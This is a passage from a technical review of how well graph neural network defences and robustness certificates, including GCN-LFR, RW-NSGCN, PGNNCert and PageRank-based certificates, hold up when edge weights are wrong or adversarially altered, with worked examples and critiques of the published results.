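If c's feature is −10, the mean turns negative once c's weight passes 0.3, so i is in the wrong class even with the correct weight of 1. The weighted median does not depend on how extreme the feature is. It stays at 1 until c's weight passes 3, then turns negative because c has more than half of the total weight. This happens whether c's feature is −1 or −10. With a feature of −1, the mean also turns negative when the weight passes 3. With a feature of −10, the weighted median is further from the correct value than the mean beyond that weight.

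A high breakdown point is therefore poor evidence of protection against wrong weights. The breakdown point is based on the number of bad neighbours, whose features can be arbitrarily large, whereas a weight attack leaves the features unchanged and gives one neighbour the influence of many. A developer could cap each neighbour's share of the weighted degree at just under half, so that no single edge could decide the median. In the message network, though, the cap would also reduce Ben's correct share of Ana's weighted degree, which is 60%.

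### Training with low frequencies

Other methods keep the weighted mean and try to learn parameters that are less sensitive to a damaged graph. *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, by Chang, Rong and colleagues, proposes GCN-LFR, which starts from the eigenvectors of the normalised adjacency matrix. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues near 1, called low-frequency components, have similar entries at connected nodes. Those with eigenvalues near −1, called high-frequency components, tend to have entries of opposite sign there.

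Adding an edge between nodes p and q changes an eigenvalue λ by approximately

2uₚu_q − λ(uₚ² + u_q²),

where uₚ and u_q are the eigenvector's entries at the two nodes. Deleting an edge changes it by the same amount in the other direction. If λ is close to 1, the size of the change is about (uₚ − u_q)², so a low-frequency component hardly moves when the edge joins two nodes with similar entries. It can move a good deal when the edge joins two different communities. Chang and colleagues conclude that low-frequency components are reliably more robust than high-frequency ones only if their eigenvalues lie in a certain range, which they call the robust interval.

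The derivation covers edge flips on a matrix of zeros and ones, but the approximation also works for weights. If an existing weight changes by a small amount δ, the eigenvalue changes by δ times the same expression, and δ cancels when we compare two components. Most existing edges in a homophilous graph join similar nodes, so most weight errors should disturb the low frequencies very little, but an attacker would choose the edges between communities.

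However, the theory wrongly assumes that all the eigenvectors can be non-negative and at right angles to each other. Two such vectors can't both be non-zero at the same node. With as many eigenvectors as nodes, each would therefore be non-zero at only one node, which is impossible in a graph with edges. The approximation doesn't need this assumption. In a numerical check on five datasets, about 40% of the low-frequency eigenvalues that Chang and colleagues examined fell within the robust interval.

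The interval depends on which edge the attacker changes, so nobody can calculate it in advance. GCN-LFR therefore trains a second network alongside the GCN. This network aggregates using only the low-frequency eigenvectors, with a learned coefficient for each, and shares its parameters Θ with the GCN. Each training round updates one of the two networks, chosen at random, to reduce its error. After training, only the GCN makes predictions.

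A wrong weight still enters the GCN's aggregation in full, so any protection would have to come from parameters that respond less to the error.

Chang and colleagues tested the method with poisoning attacks that flip edges. They used Nettack to target single nodes and Mettack, which estimates how each flip will affect training, to target the whole graph. GCNII in the table is a deeper variant of the GCN.

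| Attack, network and dataset | No defence (%) | Low rank (%) | GNNGuard (%) | GCN-LFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, one flip, GCN, Cora | 35.0 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| Nettack, one flip, GCN, Citeseer | 42.5 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Nettack, several flips, GCNII, Cora | 16.0 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Nettack, several flips, GCNII, Citeseer | 17.0 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 65.5 |
| Mettack, GCN, Cora | 70.1 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 77.7 |

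GCN-LFR clearly improves on an undefended network, but its lead over the other defences is uncertain. The one-flip test had only 40 targets, so its 2.5-point gap to GNNGuard on Cora amounts to one node. How much GCN-LFR gains under Mettack is also unclear, because a second table in the same paper shows a smaller gain on Cora under a non-targeted attack. There, the undefended GCN scores 77.1% and GCN-LFR scores 79.1%, a gain of 2 points instead of 7.6. None of the tests changed edge weights.

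### Training on weakened edges

Adversarial training searches for changes to the data that raise the network's error, then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the error on the changed data. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for edges that comes close to training on wrong weights.

A small network called a generator reads the adjacency matrix and produces a vector for each node. Each edge's value in a "soft mask" is the product of the vectors at its two ends. The method keeps the largest mask values, up to a set percentage, and subtracts them from the adjacency matrix. For example, an edge with a weight of 1 and a mask value of 0.3 ends up with a weight of 0.7. The mask covers only existing edges, so it never adds one, and it is meant only to weaken them. The published formula doesn't keep mask values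 below 1, so a weight could become negative unless the overall limit on the changes prevents it.

Training on weights that are too low may still help against weights that are too high, because an average depends only on the proportions of the weights. Lowering the weights of a and b to 0.25 brings i's average to 0.2, as does doubling c's weight. The match holds only at i, since the two changes affect a, b and c differently.

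On undamaged graphs, this training raised a GCN's accuracy from 50.72% to 53.20% on Squirrel and from 87.28% to 87.44% on Cora. The gain on Cora is much smaller than the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues also tested robustness by adding random edges, up to 30%, and by running PGD and a meta-learning attack at a perturbation rate of 5%. They show these results only in plots, and all of the attacks flip edges. (One of the methods they compare is called PerturbWeight, but it changes the model parameters.)

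They mainly propose perturbing the hidden representations instead of the graph. They point out that a change Δ to the adjacency matrix adds ΔXΘ to the first layer's result, so every change to the edges has an equivalent change to the hidden values. The same is true of a wrong weight. But not every hidden perturbation corresponds to a wrong weight, because a wrong weight can only move a node towards or away from one neighbour, while a hidden perturbation can move it in any direction. Training against hidden perturbations could therefore cover the effects of wrong weights, but also many errors that no weight could cause.

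Networks trained on attacked data sometimes resist those attacks but fail against attacks on new data. *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Cao, Li and colleagues) derives an upper bound on this gap. The paper describes structural attacks as adding or deleting edges, but its mathematics allows any change to the adjacency matrix that keeps the total change in each node's row within a limit. A limit of 2 would let an attacker raise c's weight from 1 to 3, so the theory also covers wrong weights.

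The bound grows with the attacker's limit and the number of layers, and can grow exponentially with the number of training steps. Normalisation multiplies the attacker's term by 2 / (d + 1), where d is the lowest degree in the graph. This factor is below 1 only if every node has at least two edges. The bound applies to the expected gap between training and test error, so an analyst can't use it to determine whether Ana's classification is safe.

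### RW-NSGCN and its weight attack

He, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *RW-NSGCN*, name disturbed edge weights as a threat and report an experiment on them, which makes their work look like the most direct evidence for this section. Their idea is to tell each node what it should differ from, by comparing it with distant nodes called negative samples. The network selects and uses them as follows:

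1. It finds nodes a few steps away from the target, mainly at distances of two to four edges.
2. It scores them by combining two kinds of random walk. A random walk with restart keeps returning to the target, so it favours nodes with strong connections to the target. PageRank lets the walk restart anywhere and favours nodes that are important in the whole graph. The highest-scoring nodes at each distance become candidates.
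3. It selects a varied group of candidates with a determinantal point process, a random selection rule that makes similar nodes unlikely to appear together. In the simplest case, the chance of selecting a pair with similarity s is proportional to 1 − s², which is 0.99 for a similarity of 0.1 but 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9.
4. It aggregates over the real neighbours and over the negative samples, with separate parameters for each, and subtracts a multiple of the second result from the first.

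The subtraction doesn't correct a wrong weight. The first part of step 4 is an ordinary graph convolution on the supplied adjacency matrix. If the negative samples stay the same, their contribution cancels when we calculate the change caused by the wrong weight, so the error in one layer is the same as in a GCN with the same parameters. If the random walks follow edge weights, a wrong weight can also change which nodes the method selects. Any benefit would have to come from what the network learns in training.

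He et al. tested RW-NSGCN on parts of the Pubmed graph under two attacks. One attack removed important edges, and the other modified edge weights or added random noise to them. The GCN's accuracy was 0.7183 under one attack and 0.7782 under the other, while RW-NSGCN's was 0.8838 and 0.8826.

We can learn very little about wrong weights from these figures, because the paper doesn't report how large the weight changes were, how many weights changed, or whether they changed before or after training. It gives no accuracy for the same parts of Pubmed without an attack, so we can't tell how much damage either attack did. The GCN's 0.7782 is higher than the 73.87% that He and colleagues report for a GCN on the undamaged Pubmed data.

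The names of the attacks are also confusing. According to the caption of the results chart, "CTBCA" is the attack on topology and "TWPA" is the attack on weights. But CTBCA stands for "Constant Topology and Bias Change Attack", which suggests that the edges stay in place, so we can't be sure which of the GCN's two figures belongs to which attack.

The paper reports that the accuracy of SDGCN, an earlier method with negative samples, "decreases" from 0.8533 under the topology attack to 0.8818 under the weight attack, but the second number is higher. If 0.8818 is right, RW-NSGCN beats SDGCN by at most 0.2 percentage points under the weight attack. That lead could easily be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report how much these results vary between runs.

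The introduction also defines "weight sensitivity" as a strong response to how a network's weights are initialised and optimised. The weights in this definition are model parameters. For this it cites, among other works, Wu and colleagues' paper on adversarial weight perturbation, which does not change any edge weights.

### A certificate for one layer

Experiments can show only that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a prediction. We can derive a certificate by hand for a single row-normalised layer with a limit on relative weight errors.

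Suppose the weight of each of i's three edges may be wrong by up to a fraction ε in either direction, while the self-loop stays at 1. The sign of i's average is the sign of its weighted sum, because the weighted degree is positive for any ε below 1. The sum is lowest when the weights of a and b are as low as possible and c's is as high as possible:

1 + 2(1 − ε) − (1 + ε) = 2 − 3ε.

The worst-case sum is positive as long as ε is below 2/3. If every weight may be wrong by up to 50%, that sum is 0.5 and the weighted degree is 3.5, so node i's average can't fall below 0.143. The certificate is exact, since an attacker who can change the weights by more than two thirds can reverse the average's sign. Under symmetric normalisation, the same calculation gives a limit of about 72%.

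For any node and any cut-off t, the prediction is safe if ε is smaller than

|Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − t)| / Σ wⱼ|xⱼ − t|,

where the sum on top includes the self-loop and the one below covers only the neighbours. If the result is 1 or more, no error below 100% can change the class. For Ana, the formula gives 0.9 / 8.1, the same limit of about 11% as in the comparison of budgets. With several classes and no ReLU, we use the margins between the predicted class and each rival in place of xⱼ − t, and take the smallest result.

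Under this certificate, the node with 40 connections from the single-layer section, which has 29 neighbours at +1 and 10 at −1, tolerates errors of only 20/39, or about 51%, compared with 67% for i, although both averages start at 0.5. Having many neighbours protects a node when one weight is wrong, but not when all the weights may be wrong at once in the worst possible way. The self-loop is the only input that stays correct, and it makes up a smaller share of a well-connected node's average.

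With more layers, we can calculate the lowest and highest possible value of every node in the first layer and then use these ranges as inputs to the next. ReLU causes no difficulty because it never reverses the order of two numbers. Multiplying by a negative parameter does, so the calculation has to track both ends of each range.

The result is safe but pessimistic. With ε at 50% and two layers without ReLU or parameters, this method guarantees that i's value is at least 0.184, while the lowest value an attacker can actually reach is 0.412. The ranges let c's edge have a low weight when c forms its first-layer value and a high weight when i uses that value, but a real edge has the same weight both times. The method can prove i safe up to an ε of about 63%, although in this graph no error below 100% can make i's second-layer value negative. (The worst-case bound over layers could also serve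 as a certificate, but it allows for still less of the graph's structure.)

### Certificates for edge flips

The published certificates apply the same idea to changes in the edges. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) certifies networks that aggregate with personalised PageRank. Such a network computes class scores for each node from that node's own features, then averages them over the whole graph, weighting each node's scores by how often a random walk from the target node visits it. At every step the walk follows an edge with probability α and returns to the target with probability 1 − α.

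This kind of aggregation already gives some protection against wrong weights, because a node's own share of its average never falls below 1 − α. In the four-node example with the features as scores, α = 0.5 and no self-loops, i's value is 0.778. If c's weight grows without limit, i's value falls only to 0.333, whereas in the row-normalised GCN layer it would fall to almost −1.

The analyst divides the possible edges into fixed ones, which no attacker can change, and fragile ones, which an attacker can switch on or off. The number of flips may be limited at each node, across the whole graph, or both. For a limit at each node, Bojchevski and Günnemann find the exact worst case by treating the problem as a game in which the walk collects a reward at every node it visits. The reward is the negative of the score margin there, so the attacker wants it to be high. The algorithm calculates the expected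 total reward from each node, flips the edges at each node that raise that total the most, and repeats until no flip helps. One run for each pair of classes is enough to check every node in the graph. A limit on the whole graph makes the problem much harder, so they instead calculate a lower bound on the margin, which can prove a node safe but can't prove it vulnerable.

The certificate doesn't cover wrong weights because its fragile edges can only be 0 or 1, but extending it looks feasible. At each node, the algorithm could set each weight to the top or bottom of its permitted range, as in the one-layer certificate, instead of flipping edges. For directed edges this should still give the exact worst case, because each node's outgoing weights can vary independently of other nodes' weights. An undirected edge has one weight that affects both its ends, so treating the two directions separately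 would give a valid but pessimistic bound, like the two-layer calculation above.

Single-node certificates also underestimate how many predictions survive an attack on a whole graph. Suppose an attacker needs a total weight change of 2 to flip any one of ten nodes, and the nodes are so far apart that no change affects two of them. With a budget of 6, the attacker could flip any of the ten, so separate certificates would protect none. But the budget is enough to flip only three, so at least seven predictions must survive. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into an optimisation problem that combines single-node certificates and accounts for which parts of the graph each prediction depends on. On Citeseer, this raised the average number of certifiable feature changes from 7 to 351.

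Some attacks are also incompatible. Lowering the message count between Ana and Ben would weaken Ana's classification but move Ben's average away from the cut-off, so an attacker would have to raise the same count to weaken Ben's. Schuchardt and colleagues count added and deleted entries in binary matrices, but their method accepts single-node certificates from any source. A version for weights would therefore mainly have to replace the counts of entries with amounts of weight.

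### Does the voting certificate cover wrong weights?

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, promise a guarantee against "arbitrary" perturbations of the training data. Their method, PGNNCert, divides the edges among, say, 50 subgraphs, each containing every node. It trains a separate classifier on each subgraph and lets the classifiers vote. A change to one edge affects only one subgraph and therefore at most one vote. If a class wins by 34 votes to 14, an attacker would have to change at least 11 votes to reverse the result, or 10 if the runner-up wins ties.

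By "arbitrary", Li and colleagues mean any combination of added or deleted edges, added or deleted nodes, and altered features. They don't mention changed weights, but the proof can cover them too. The method assigns each edge to a subgraph by applying a hash function (a fixed rule that turns text into a number) to the names of its two nodes. A wrong weight doesn't change the names, so the edge stays in the same subgraph and can affect only one vote, however large the error is.

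This works only if each classifier normalises the weights within its own subgraph. If the software normalised weights across the whole graph first, a wrong weight between Ana and Carla would also change the coefficient of the edge between Ana and Ben, which is probably in another subgraph, so one error could change several votes. In a second version of the method, which assigns each direction of an edge to a subgraph by its sending node, one wrong undirected weight can change two votes.

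The guarantee is strong when few edges are wrong. With 60 subgraphs, the second version correctly classified 58.8% of the test papers in Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, with a proof that these classifications would survive 25 changed votes. In the standard setting with 50 subgraphs, both versions lowered a GCN's ordinary accuracy on Cora-ML from 73% to 68%.

Much of this robustness comes from making little use of the graph. The average paper in Cora-ML has about six links, so at most about six of the 50 subgraphs contain any of them. The other classifiers use only the paper's own features. That is reasonable when the features are informative, but Ana's feature is not. At least 48 of the 50 classifiers would receive none of her edges. There is also a 98% chance that her edges to Ben and Carla would be in different subgraphs, and then no classifier would compare 15 messages with 9.

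The voting certificate also can't handle small errors on every edge. If all the sensors in a traffic network may be wrong by 10%, every subgraph contains wrong weights and all 50 votes might change. The one-layer certificate covers this case because it limits the size of the errors, not their number, but it doesn't cover a single weight that is a hundred times too large.
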